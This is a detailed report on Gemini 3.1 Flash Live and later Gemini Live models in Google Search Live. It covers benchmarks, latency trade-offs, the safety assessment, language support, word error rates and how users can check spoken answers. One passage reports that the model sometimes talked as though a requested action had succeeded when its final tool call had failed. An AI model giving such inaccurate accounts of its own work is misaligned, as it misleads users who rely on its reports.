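Google published results from three tests when it released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March 2026. Audio MultiChallenge covers long spoken conversations, Big Bench Audio covers spoken logic and counting problems, and ComplexFuncBench Audio covers the use of outside tools. The model beat its predecessor on all three. Google's headline figures come from the high thinking level, where the model took about three seconds to start speaking. At the minimal level it started in about one second but scored much lower on the two tests for which Google published results at both levels. Google has not disclosed which level Search Live used.

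The model card gives most of the scores below. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a short companion document, adds the December 2025 model's results at the minimal level.

| Test | Who ran it | March model, high | March model, minimal | December model, high | December model, minimal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Audio MultiChallenge | Scale AI | 36.1% | 26.8% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Big Bench Audio | Artificial Analysis | 95.9% | 70.5% | 90.7% | 69% |
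| ComplexFuncBench Audio | Google | 90.8% | Not published | 71.5% | Not published |

### Audio MultiChallenge

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, ran this test. The model takes part in a conversation of several turns. According to Google DeepMind, it has to follow instructions, stay consistent with its own earlier replies, use what it heard before, and cope when speakers correct themselves. In an invented example, a user asks for short answers, then several turns later asks about trains "on Tuesday, no, sorry, Wednesday". A good reply would be short and about Wednesday. Google reports the score as a percentage but doesn't explain what a reply must get right to pass.

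The March model scored 36.1%, the highest of the seven results in Google's chart, which covers only models that reply in speech. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5 scored 34.7%. The chart's axis stops at 40%, so the March model's bar nearly fills it, although the model fell short on almost two-thirds of the test.

Google DeepMind wrote in its launch post that the model "leads" this test with thinking on. With thinking at the minimal level, the model scored 26.8%, about eight points below GPT-Realtime 1.5 but above GPT-Realtime, an older OpenAI model that scored 20.4%.

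The comparison with the December model is more useful for judging whether Search Live improved. At minimal thinking, the March model scored almost twice as high as the December model and even beat the December model's score at high thinking. The improvement therefore holds whichever of the two levels Search Live used before and after the change. It matters in Search Live because follow-up questions often make sense only in light of earlier ones.

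### Big Bench Audio

Google's model card describes this test incorrectly. It presents Big Bench Audio as a test of listening, in which each recording of speech or natural sounds comes with a written question, and the skills include recognising sounds and identifying accents. Artificial Analysis, the independent testing company that created the benchmark and ran it on the March model, describes something quite different. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, it consists of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions, with 250 in each of four categories:

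- whether a conclusion follows logically from the statements before it;
- whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point;
- how many things of one kind are in a list, such as the fruits among someone's possessions;
- whether the last person in a chain is telling the truth, when each person comments on the honesty of the one before.

Google labels the results "Speech Reasoning" in its chart and credits Artificial Analysis, so the scores almost certainly come from the reasoning test. They are not evidence that the March model could recognise an accent or diagnose a strange noise from a washing machine.

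The questions are spoken in 23 synthetic voices, and the model has to answer in speech. A second AI model uses the question and the official answer to mark the tested model's answer right or wrong. Three of the four categories have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed every time would get about 375 questions right.

The March model scored 95.9% at high thinking, second in Google's chart to Step-Audio R1.1 at 97.0%. At minimal thinking it scored 70.5%, the lowest of the eight results. It got about 41 questions wrong at the high level and about 295 at the minimal level. Such problems require keeping track of intermediate results, which the model evidently did poorly when it had to answer almost at once.

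The gain over the December model also nearly disappears at the minimal thinking level, where the new model scored 70.5% and the December model 69%. That difference of about 15 questions in 1,000 could easily be chance. If Search Live used minimal thinking, its users probably got a model that followed conversations better but was hardly any better at working through logical problems.

### ComplexFuncBench Audio

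Google ran the third test itself, through the Live API. The original ComplexFuncBench is a written test about travel booking, in which the model makes a series of tool calls that depend on one another. For example, to book a hotel for the night a flight lands, the model must first find the flight and read its arrival date. Google converted each written prompt into synthetic speech and kept the published scoring method.

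The March model scored 90.8%, up from 71.5% for the December model and 66.0% for a version from September 2025. Its error rate was about a third of the December model's. The gain was the largest of the three at the high thinking level, and it is relevant to Search Live because a web search is also a tool call. But Google's chart includes only Google's models, all at high thinking, so it doesn't show how the March model compared with its rivals or how well it used tools when it had to reply quickly.

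Artificial Analysis has published results that help with both questions, including scores on τ-Voice, a test designed by Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. A simulated caller brings a problem with an airline, a shop or a phone company, and the model passes if that company's database ends up in the correct state. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists the March model at 37.7% with high thinking and 26.2% with minimal thinking on the first version of τ-Voice. The December model scored 22.8% and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5 scored 38.8%. The March model had therefore improved, but most of the gain disappeared when it used minimal thinking to reply faster. With high thinking, it was about level with OpenAI's model.

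The other result comes from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), in which paid participants carried out the same task in calls with two models, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they preferred. Some tasks, such as ordering two pizzas and a side dish for under $45, required the model to use tools. In the August results, the March model at minimal thinking completed 74.6% of these tasks, while OpenAI's GPT Realtime, then a year old, completed 89.4%.

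Artificial Analysis also found that some conversations sounded as though the model had done what the caller asked, even though the final tool call had failed. The same problem could occur in Search Live if the model talks as though it has looked something up when the search returned nothing useful.

### Quality against delay

The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported that Artificial Analysis measured the model's response time at launch as 2.98 seconds at high thinking and 0.96 seconds at minimal. The high setting scored about 25 percentage points higher on Big Bench Audio. The low and medium levels presumably fell in between, but Google published no scores for them.

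Search Live probably used one of the lower thinking levels. Minimal was the default for developers, and a three-second silence is long for a conversation. Search Live also needs time to run web searches, which Artificial Analysis' figures for the developer interface presumably don't include. Cost would have been a weaker reason to limit thinking, since Artificial Analysis puts the developer price at $1.50 per hour of incoming speech at minimal and $1.75 at high.

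On the other hand, Google might have set a higher level for Search because a wrong search answer does more harm than a slow one, or varied the level with the difficulty of the question. The published scores therefore give, at best, a range for Search Live. The 95.9% score is the top of that range and comes from a test that involves no searching, so it doesn't measure Search Live's accuracy.

Google's claims of greater speed also depend on the thinking setting. Artificial Analysis lists an earlier Gemini 2.5 speech model at 3.87 seconds with thinking and 0.63 without. Its 90.7% score on Big Bench Audio matches the one Google reports for the December model, so the two may well be the same. If so, the March model was faster than the December model when both reasoned at length and slower when neither did.

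People seem to have minded the longer delay less than these numbers might suggest. In the August arena results, the March model ranked first for preference when set to minimal thinking, with 1,046 points, and second when set to high thinking, with 1,014. These are Elo ratings, and on the usual scale a 32-point lead means that people would choose the faster version about 55% of the time. Artificial Analysis found that the models people preferred tended to reply quickly and sound natural. The March model still ranked second with a three-second delay, so its voice probably mattered a lot.

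A smooth conversation also depends on when the model speaks. Artificial Analysis tests this with part of Full Duplex Bench, which checks whether a model waits while the user pauses, takes its turn at the right time, responds to interruptions, and keeps talking when the listener just says "mm-hmm". The March model scored 72.3% with minimal thinking and 74.3% with high thinking, up from 44.0% for the December model. OpenAI's GPT Realtime of August 2025 scored 93.9%. Search Live may therefore still have answered too soon when users paused, unless Google had changed the default settings.

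### What the three tests leave out

None of the three tests in the model card measures whether search answers are true. Big Bench Audio questions contain all the information needed to answer them, and the travel test checks whether the model makes the right tool calls. A model could do well on both and still misread a web page or rely on an unreliable one.

The published tests don't cover the camera. The model hears the tasks and never has to identify a plant, read a label or connect the word "this" with an object in view. When a user asks Search Live about the back of a television, the scores indicate how well the model might handle the conversation once it has recognised the socket, but recognising the socket may be harder.

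Google used the model to open Search Live to speakers of dozens of languages, but it gives only one score per test, with no breakdown by language. The independent tests don't compare languages either. The simulated callers in τ-Voice all speak English, some with strong Bengali, Sichuan or French accents.

### The safety assessment

Google assessed the March model's risk of severe harm mainly by inference. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody acts to prevent it. The framework covers help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation.

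To assess Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which gives that model longer to reason. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes Pro as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks at the time. In Deep Think mode, Pro had not reached any of the critical levels. Google's assessments also showed that Flash Live was less capable than Pro, so Google concluded that Flash Live was unlikely to reach them.

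This argument is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, because speech is unlikely to make a model dangerous if it can't solve the hard technical problems. It is weaker for manipulation, because a warm voice that replies within a second might persuade people more than better arguments in text would. Google's card for the speech model reports no test of spoken persuasion.

The assessment also has little bearing on everyday harm. Google's safety policies prohibit medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, for example. Its staff tested the model against those policies with automated checks, human reviewers and deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, but the card doesn't include the results. Users therefore can't learn from it how often the model gave unsafe advice about a medicine.

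### The models that replaced it

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live powered Search Live for less than six months. Google replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Live on 15 September 2026, according to *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 3.8 Live* (Schwartz, 2026). Rajan Patel, a vice president of engineering for Search, promised more helpful answers and more natural conversations, and said users could change languages partway through one.

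Google released a second model on the same day, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, but Patel named only 3.8 Live as the model in Search Live. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* recommends the extended version for difficult, multi-step problems and describes another, presumably 3.8 Live, as suited to large numbers of conversations at low cost.

The next change came eleven weeks later, on 2 December 2026, when Google announced Gemini 4 Live. Schwartz reported that it was already running in Search Live. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) gives its time to first audio as 0.39 seconds, which Google described as more than three times faster than 3.8 Live.

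All the scores below come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in early December 2026. The March model's Big Bench Audio scores are slightly higher there than they were at launch, so a difference of less than a point between two models probably means little.

| Model and thinking level | In Search Live from | Big Bench Audio | Full Duplex Bench | Arena tasks completed | Preference (Elo) | Seconds to first audio |
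|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 26 March | 71.3% | 72.3% | 74.1% | 1,078 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 26 March | 96.6% | 74.3% | 73.1% | 1,063 | 2.99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 15 September | 91.7% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 1,063 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 2 December | 98.3% | 94.5% | 90.8% | 949 | 0.39 |

Gemini 3.8 Live largely removed the trade-off that limited the March model. It took about a fifth of a second longer to start than the March model at minimal thinking, but scored 20 points higher on Big Bench Audio and completed far more of the arena tasks. Its turn-taking score was also higher, and people liked talking to it about as much.

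Gemini 4 Live was faster still and reasoned better, but people liked it less. On the usual Elo scale, the 129-point gap means they would choose the March model at minimal thinking over it about two times in three. The arena tests bookings and customer enquiries rather than searches, so Search Live users may have different preferences. The 0.39 seconds covers only the wait for the first sound. Google has not published the thinking level that Search Live uses with this model either.

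Two other figures for the new models could mislead if compared with earlier scores. McNeal reports that Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on the second version of τ-Voice, about 14% better than the previous model. The March model's 37.7% comes from the first version, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable. The other figure is Artificial Analysis's overall index, which combines several tests. The index included turn-taking when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in June, but by December human preference and task completion had replaced turn-taking, so a model's index score could change even if the model did not.

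Despite its name, Gemini 4 Live seems to share much with the model it replaced. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live* is a software directory's summary of Google's model card. It describes the model as based mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, as the March model was, with some abilities from the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen. It also gives the same knowledge cutoff as the March model, January 2025.

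## Testing the language support

In March 2026 Google opened Search Live to every language in which AI Mode was available. Google's availability page listed 96 languages in mid-April. Google has not published accuracy figures for Search Live in any of them. Independent researchers have tested other Gemini models on speech from India, Africa and elsewhere, with very uneven results. One model had an error rate of about 8% when Americans spoke English in quiet conditions, while another had an error rate of 35% in Malayalam.

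### Which languages the release covered

The availability page has 98 entries, but Chinese and Serbian each appear twice, once for each script. Script makes no difference to speech, so Google evidently compiled the list with reading and typing in mind. Google lists Simplified and Traditional Chinese but doesn't specify whether users can speak to Search Live in Cantonese. The list includes Brazilian Portuguese but not European Portuguese.

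Some news reports confused this count with two others. In their post for developers, Fortin and Schaeff gave "more than 90" as the number of languages for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, while "more than 200" is the number of countries and territories where Search Live became available. iPhone in Canada's *Google Search Live Now Available Worldwide* (2026) applied the model's figure to Search Live, reporting that it worked in 90 languages. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered conversational Search Live tool is going global* put the number at 98, presumably by counting the entries on the AI Mode list.

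The model supports nearly the same languages as AI Mode. In October 2026, Google's developer guide listed 99 languages for the Live API, counting Chinese and Portuguese twice. The 97 distinct languages are AI Mode's 96 plus Assamese. The guide also covers newer models, so the March model may not have supported exactly the same set.

Google may have needed a new model for the release to support more languages. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* gives a figure of 24 languages, apparently for the previous speech model. If Search Live had the same limit, it could not have covered most of AI Mode's languages before March.

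In India, the release added at least nine languages to English and Hindi. Google's *Search Live comes to more Indian languages* (2026) lists Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu, followed by "and more". The unlisted languages probably include Punjabi, which was on the AI Mode list. Because Assamese was missing from that list, its roughly 15 million speakers apparently had to use another language.

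Google's country head for Canada confirmed that people there could use Search Live in English and French, according to PPC Land. The AI Mode list had a single entry for French, so someone in Quebec could not tell from it whether Google had tested the model on their accent as well as a Parisian one. The list did not include Cree or Inuktitut, two of Canada's Indigenous languages.

### What "inherently multilingual" can mean

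Google did not define this phrase in its announcement. The phrase could mean that one model serves all languages, that the model does not translate through English, that users don't have to change a setting, or that they can mix languages in one sentence. Google's documentation supports some of these readings much better than others.

Google documents a single model for all the languages. This makes a worldwide release easier, because Google can update every language at once, but it doesn't ensure that the model works equally well in each. Models usually learn a language better with more training data, and there are far more recordings of English than of Wolof.

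PPC Land wrote that Google described the multilingual ability as part of the model's architecture rather than a translation layer. Google's announcement doesn't include that claim, though it is plausible for a model that works directly with sound. Even if it is true, Search Live could still turn a Tamil question into English search terms, read English pages and answer in Tamil. That might help when few Tamil pages exist, but Google has not published which languages Search Live searches in.

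There is good evidence that users don't need to change a setting. According to Google's developer guide, native audio models choose the language automatically, and developers cannot set it. This is convenient in a household that speaks two languages, but it removes an easy remedy when the model chooses the wrong one. In Schaeff's demonstration, the March model introduced a poem in English although he had asked for it in German. A Search Live user who has this problem can ask for the reply in a particular language.

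Mixing languages within a sentence is harder, and very common in India. A Hindi speaker might ask, "Is phone ki battery kitne hours chalegi?", which uses three English words to ask how many hours a phone's battery will last. Google's *Audio transcription* states that Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, released in August 2026, can handle changes of language within and between sentences. Google's launch posts made no such claim for the March model. For its predecessor, Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* stated that users could switch languages without setup. Such switches are easier to handle if users finish one sentence before changing language.

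Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that Google's live translation model can have trouble detecting languages when speakers have non-native accents, use similar languages or switch rapidly between languages. The warning doesn't cover Search Live, but Search Live also has to detect the language from audio. Users who speak Hindi and Urdu, or who often mix languages, should test it before they rely on it.

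### How to read a word error rate

Most studies of speech recognition report a word error rate. Researchers compare the machine's transcript with a correct one and count the substituted, missing and added words. They then divide the total by the number of words actually spoken:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added) ÷ words spoken

Suppose someone asks, "Can I take this tablet with grapefruit juice?" and the transcript is "Can I take this table with grapefruit?" The speaker said eight words. The transcript has one wrong word ("table") and one missing word ("juice"), so the rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. If the program had also added a word, the rate would be 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%.

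The rate can exceed 100% because a program can add more words than the speaker said. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) reports a rate of 125.6% for one system in Odia.

This measure counts every word equally, although some matter much more than others. In the example, a model could still give useful advice without "juice", but "table" makes the question meaningless. *AfriVox-v2* (2026), a test of speech recognition in African languages, therefore also gives separate rates for recordings that contain names or numbers, the words a search most often depends on.

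Comparing word error rates between languages also needs care. Malayalam often uses one long word where English uses several, so a mistake in one ending can make the whole word wrong. Thai is normally written without spaces between words, so its rate depends on how the software divides the text. This may partly explain a result in *AHELM* (2025), where older Gemini models and their rivals did about as well in Finnish as in English but much worse in Thai. Thai belongs to a language family unrelated to Sanskrit and has only borrowed words from it, but *AHELM* calls the result surprising because it describes both Thai and Bengali as based on Sanskrit.

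### What independent tests found

Most of the tests below used general Gemini models that accept recordings, and none of the Gemini error rates comes from a live model. The results help identify which languages and conditions cause trouble, but they don't measure Search Live's own error rate.

#### Indian languages

*SraVaani 1.0* (2026) presents a new speech recogniser and compares it with Gemini 3 Flash and two other systems. It gives figures for eight of the nine languages Google named in its Indian announcement. Each figure below is an average over five to seven collections of recordings.

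| Language | Hours of test audio | Gemini 3 Flash | Best of the four systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gujarati | 12.6 | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Marathi | 17.6 | 21.9% | 19.4% |
| Bengali | 32.3 | 24.7% | 19.8% |
| Telugu | 17.8 | 28.9% | 25.1% |
| Odia | 12.7 | 32.8% | 25.7% |
| Kannada | 13.9 | 32.9% | 27.4% |
| Tamil | 30.8 | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| Malayalam | 9.2 | 35.4% | 27.7% |

The new recogniser's developers also chose the comparison, so they had a reason to prefer tests that suit it. In Gujarati, Gemini 3 Flash almost matched the best system, so its errors probably came mostly from difficult recordings. In Tamil and Malayalam it was eight or nine points behind, which suggests that a better model would have recognised more of the same speech. Even the best system had error rates of at least 25% in all four Dravidian languages, which are spoken mainly in southern India.

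The agricultural study shows how much a product's quality can vary by language. Google's Speech-to-Text, a separate transcription service, had the lowest error rates in Hindi (16.2%) and Telugu (33.2%), but its rate in Odia was 70.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent, with error rates of 18.5% in Hindi, 37.9% in Telugu and 37.8% in Odia.

Those Gemini figures count only the best-matching speaker in each recording. Without that adjustment, Gemini's error rate in Hindi was 53.5%, apparently because it also transcribed other people. Search Live faces the same difficulty when a user asks a question in a busy shop or with family in the room.

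The languages ranked similarly on medical speech. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), Gemini's word error rate was 14.2% in English, 18.5% in Hindi and 35.0% in Kannada. The study also found that Google's Speech-to-Text mostly left words out in Kannada, while a system from the Indian company Sarvam often added words in Hindi and English. It attributes the added words to the model inventing or repeating them. Missing words may make a search question vague, and invented ones can lead to results on the wrong subject.

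#### African languages

In *AfriVox-v2*, Sahara-v2 had the lowest average word error rate on spontaneous speech, at 23.8%. Gemini 3 Flash was also tested, so its average must have been higher. The researchers specified the language for models that allowed it, an advantage that Search Live users may not have.

The study also compared spontaneous speech with an earlier collection of recordings, mostly of people reading aloud. The models did noticeably worse on spontaneous speech in languages including Yoruba and Amharic, though some models did better on it in Swahili and Kinyarwanda. All four languages are on the AI Mode list. A Yoruba speaker who tests Search Live by reading prepared sentences aloud may therefore get better results than in ordinary conversation.

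*NaijaS2ST* (2026) tested translation from Nigerian languages into spoken English, using a model it lists as Gemini 3.1. Participants recorded their speech in quiet places. When the model replied in a British accent, it scored 63.2 for Hausa, 62.6 for Naijá (Nigerian Pidgin), 60.3 for Yoruba and 51.4 for Igbo. The scores are automatic ratings of translation quality, not percentages of correct words, and higher is better. Neither Igbo nor Naijá is on the AI Mode list. Naijá may have scored well because it takes much of its vocabulary from English.

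#### Accents in English

Even English speakers get different results, especially in noise. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with American, Indian and British accents. The researchers paired the speech with still pictures of faces and compared quiet recordings with ones that had other voices in the background. In the noisy recordings, the main speaker's voice was about three times as powerful as the background.

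| Accent | Error rate in quiet | Error rate with background voices |
|---|---:|---:|
| American | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Indian | 9.8% | 38.0% |
| British | 9.9% | 41.9% |

Background voices widened the gap between American and Indian speakers from less than two points to about 14. The figure for British speakers with background voices has a margin of error of 14 points either way, so the test doesn't establish whether British or Indian speakers fared worse. Fortin and Schaeff gave no figures by accent for the March model's better handling of noise.

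#### Google's average for its newest transcription model

Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* reports a word error rate of 5.5% for live transcription on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud, averaged over "a set of top languages and locales". This is a good result for those languages, but a low average can hide large differences between them, and it gives a Malayalam or Yoruba speaker little idea of what to expect.

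### Three reasons for a bad answer

When Search Live gives a poor answer in Tamil, it may have misheard the question, heard it correctly but answered badly in Tamil, or found few good pages about the subject. Word error rates measure only mishearing.

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) helps distinguish mishearing from weak answers. The researchers gave models the same conversational tests in text and in speech, in several languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not a live model, passed 12,089 of the 14,040 tests in text. It also passed about 90% of those 12,089 in speech.

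Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 2,622 of the spoken tests. It had passed 1,169 of these in text, so the change to speech probably caused most of those failures. It failed the other 1,453, more than half, in text as well, so better speech recognition alone would probably not have prevented those failures. The division is not exact, because the model also passed 498 tests only in speech, which suggests that some results varied by chance.

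The quality of the answers also varies by language. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) compared models that process speech directly with a two-step system, which used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe the question and Aya, a multilingual text model, to answer it. The models generally did best in languages they were trained on. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the best commercial model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, did worse than the two-step system.

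Search Live can give poor answers in a language with few good web pages, even if the model speaks that language perfectly. If someone in Senegal asks in Wolof how to treat a millet disease, Search Live may find almost nothing written in Wolof. It could use French or English pages instead, but their advice may assume a different climate or recommend a pesticide that isn't sold in Senegal. In typed AI Mode, Google sometimes shows only web links when it lacks confidence in an AI answer. Google has not explained how Search Live responds aloud in that situation.

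A user can often find the cause with a few checks:

1. Ask Search Live to repeat the question in the same language. If it repeats something different, it probably misheard.
2. Type the question into AI Mode in that language. If the typed answer is good, the problem probably lies in the speech or in the model behind it, since typed AI Mode may use a different one.
3. If the typed answer is also poor, look for pages on the subject with an ordinary search. If there are good pages in the language, the model probably used them badly. If there are hardly any, try the question in another language and check whether the answer applies locally.

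### A test anyone can run

Twenty questions are enough to tell whether Search Live is unusable in a language. A useful estimate of its accuracy takes about 100 questions, which one person can ask over a few evenings.

1. Write questions with short answers that are easy to verify. Include local place names, prices, dates and the kinds of question you would really ask. If you normally mix languages, do so here too.
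2. Find the correct answers before you start, so that a confident reply doesn't influence your judgement.
3. Ask each question aloud in a new session, at normal speed and in a place where you would use Search Live. A new session prevents earlier questions from giving away the subject.
4. Mark each answer right or wrong. Note separately any reply in the wrong language, and use the checks above to find the cause of each wrong answer.
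5. Write down the date. In December 2026 the test would measure Gemini 4 Live, and Google may replace that model within months.

Testers may also want to decide beforehand how to treat information that appears only on the screen. Schwartz reports that the new visual replies can include product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions. A correct answer that is shown but not spoken doesn't help someone who isn't looking at the phone.

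If 90 of 100 answers are correct, the measured accuracy is 90%, but another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The usual formula for the uncertainty at a 95% confidence level is:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100) = 0.059

The margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy for such questions could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. With 18 correct answers out of 20, the measured accuracy is also 90%, but the margin grows to about 13 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 400 questions.

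The formula doesn't work at the extremes. If all 100 answers are correct, it gives an uncertainty of zero, although Search Live could still have an error rate of up to about 3%. The formula also accounts only for random error. One person's voice can't represent everyone who speaks a language, so it helps to have an older relative or someone with a different accent ask some of the questions.

A bilingual user can compare two languages by asking Search Live the same questions in both. Suppose it answers 76 of 100 questions correctly in both English and Tamil, 14 only in English, 4 only in Tamil, and 6 in neither. It then scores 90 in English and 80 in Tamil, but only the 18 questions with different results help show which language works better. If the two languages worked equally well, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would happen only about 3% of the time, so the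 difference is probably real. Asking half the questions in Tamil first and the rest in English first avoids favouring one language if Search Live or the user changes during the test.

Developers can run a more controlled version of this test through the Live API. They can send the model the same recordings several times and request transcripts of the speech, then calculate the word error rate as well as count correct answers. In October 2026 Google still listed the March model there as an old preview version, so developers could compare it directly with Gemini 3.8 Live in any of the listed languages.

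## Checking a spoken answer

A test of 100 questions can estimate how often Search Live is right, but it doesn't help someone judge the answer they have just heard. That answer may be wrong because Search Live misheard the question, misidentified what the camera showed, relied on a poor web page, or misstated what a good page says. A check that catches one of these errors can easily miss the others.

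### Four errors, one bicycle tyre

In an invented example, a cyclist props a phone beside a soft tyre and asks whether 50 psi (pounds per square inch) is enough. The tyre is a fairly wide one from a commuting bike, and its maker recommends 45 to 70 psi, so 50 is enough for most riders.

"Fifty" and "fifteen" sound alike. If Search Live hears "fifteen", it will correctly reply that fifteen is far too low. The transcript will often show the wrong number, but a correct number doesn't prove that Search Live heard correctly, so the cyclist can also repeat the question with "five zero" and see whether the answer changes.

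Suppose Search Live hears the number correctly but mistakes the tyre for a narrow racing one and recommends 90 psi. As with a misidentified houseplant, checking the links won't reveal the mistake, but showing the tyre from another angle might. The cyclist can turn the wheel until the size on the sidewall faces the phone, ask Search Live to read it aloud, and then ask about the pressure again. Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* reports a similar mistake with a face, in which AI Mode identified the former Univision presenter Jorge Ramos as CNN's Anderson Cooper.

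Search Live may take a precise figure from a poor source and give it with no conditions attached. For example, it might recognise the tyre but take its advice from a forum post by a much heavier rider. To catch this, the cyclist has to open the linked page and check who wrote it and which tyre they were describing. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that an AI Overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum. Its sources were a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

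The hardest error to notice is an inaccurate summary of a reliable page. The tyre maker's page lists 70 psi as the maximum, but Search Live gives it as the recommended pressure. Checking the tyre, the source and the number won't reveal the mistake, so the cyclist has to read the sentence around the number. Asking "What are the lowest and highest pressures for this tyre?" may also help. If Search Live now gives 70 psi as the upper limit, its first answer was misleading. In another of The Decoder's cases, Google found the right tourism website for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river to the west of the town.

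Asking again is a limited check, because two matching answers may come from the same inaccurate web page. The tyre's sidewall is better evidence for the cyclist, since makers usually print the pressure there. A label, a manual or a measurement is often quicker to check than a web page.

Search Live's advice may do damage even when it interprets the picture correctly. In May 2024, before Search Live existed, Google demonstrated video search with a film camera whose lever had stuck. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Gemini identified the problem, but Google's video highlighted a harmful suggestion to open the back of the camera, which would expose the film to light. When there are several possible fixes, it is safer to start with one that the user can undo.

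### How often AI search answers are right

The studies below all tested written answers rather than Search Live's spoken ones. The closest evidence is on AI Mode, which Search Live runs inside. *Google Search* (2026), by the family technology reviewer Common Sense Media, tested AI Mode and AI Overviews from 19 May to 1 July 2026. It used accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

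On questions with a known answer, such as who holds a public office, AI Mode was right 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the run. On news from the previous few days, it was fully accurate only about 75% of the time. It often got details wrong even when it had the subject right. For instance, when asked about a disease outbreak, it named the correct disease but gave case numbers that didn't match the official ones. These rates are rough because they come from a set of 280 prompts that also covered AI Overviews. Google told Common Sense Media that it had since made changes to address some of the prompts.

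When testers asked about events that had never happened, AI Mode rejected the false premise about 80% of the time and AI Overviews about half the time. One AI Overview listed the final provisions of a bill "signed into law", although the bill had not been signed. A user can reduce the risk of a false answer by asking whether something happened before asking how or when.

Common Sense Media repeated questions about history, and 43% of the repeats produced materially different answers. A changed answer is a reason to open the sources, but it doesn't show which version is correct.

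Three other studies from 2026 examined AI Overviews in more detail. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that Oumi, an AI company, ran for the New York Times using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with short answers. With Gemini 3, 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the passages they linked to. Search Engine Land reports that the test covered 4,326 searches. Webb's detailed results for Gemini 3 cover 1,609, because Oumi kept only the overviews whose linked passages it could find.

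Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They split these into factual claims and had an AI model compare each with the cited pages. About 4% of the claims conflicted with a cited page, and another 7% did not appear in the cited pages. In one overview, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited pages it loops around the Moon without entering orbit.

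In the most recent of the three papers, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions from an OpenAI health test to Google on 16–18 September 2026. They got much worse results than Xu and colleagues, partly because they used a different standard for support.

| Study | Material | What a claim had to match | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | The passages Google linked to | 67% |
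| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, half of them about sport | Any page cited in the overview | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions averaging 44 words | The pages cited for that statement | About 57% |

A user who opens one link and reads the highlighted passage will probably see results closer to those in the first or third row. Xu and colleagues' higher figure includes claims whose support was elsewhere on the page or on another cited page. The health estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Agnoli and colleagues' software classed only 47% of the statements as supported, but people who checked a sample were more lenient, so the researchers raised the estimate.

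*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes Google as saying that Oumi's study "has serious holes" because it uses one AI to grade another and relies on a benchmark full of errors. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the original questions and on Google's corrected version. Errors in the answer key could change the 91% but would barely affect the 67%, because Oumi judged support from the linked passages alone. The objection to AI graders is stronger, since Webb mentions a manual check of only 25 correct overviews, and Agnoli and colleagues found that an earlier version of Oumi's grader was too strict.

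A claim may be true even if the linked page doesn't support it. In Oumi's test, 52% of the overviews gave the right answer but also made at least one claim that the linked passages didn't support. A user who can't find a statement on the linked page should treat it as unconfirmed and look for it elsewhere.

In the health study, Agnoli and colleagues also had an AI model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions. In 2,065 cases the physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. The overviews did much better on emergencies, giving a suitably urgent referral in 94.9% of cases.

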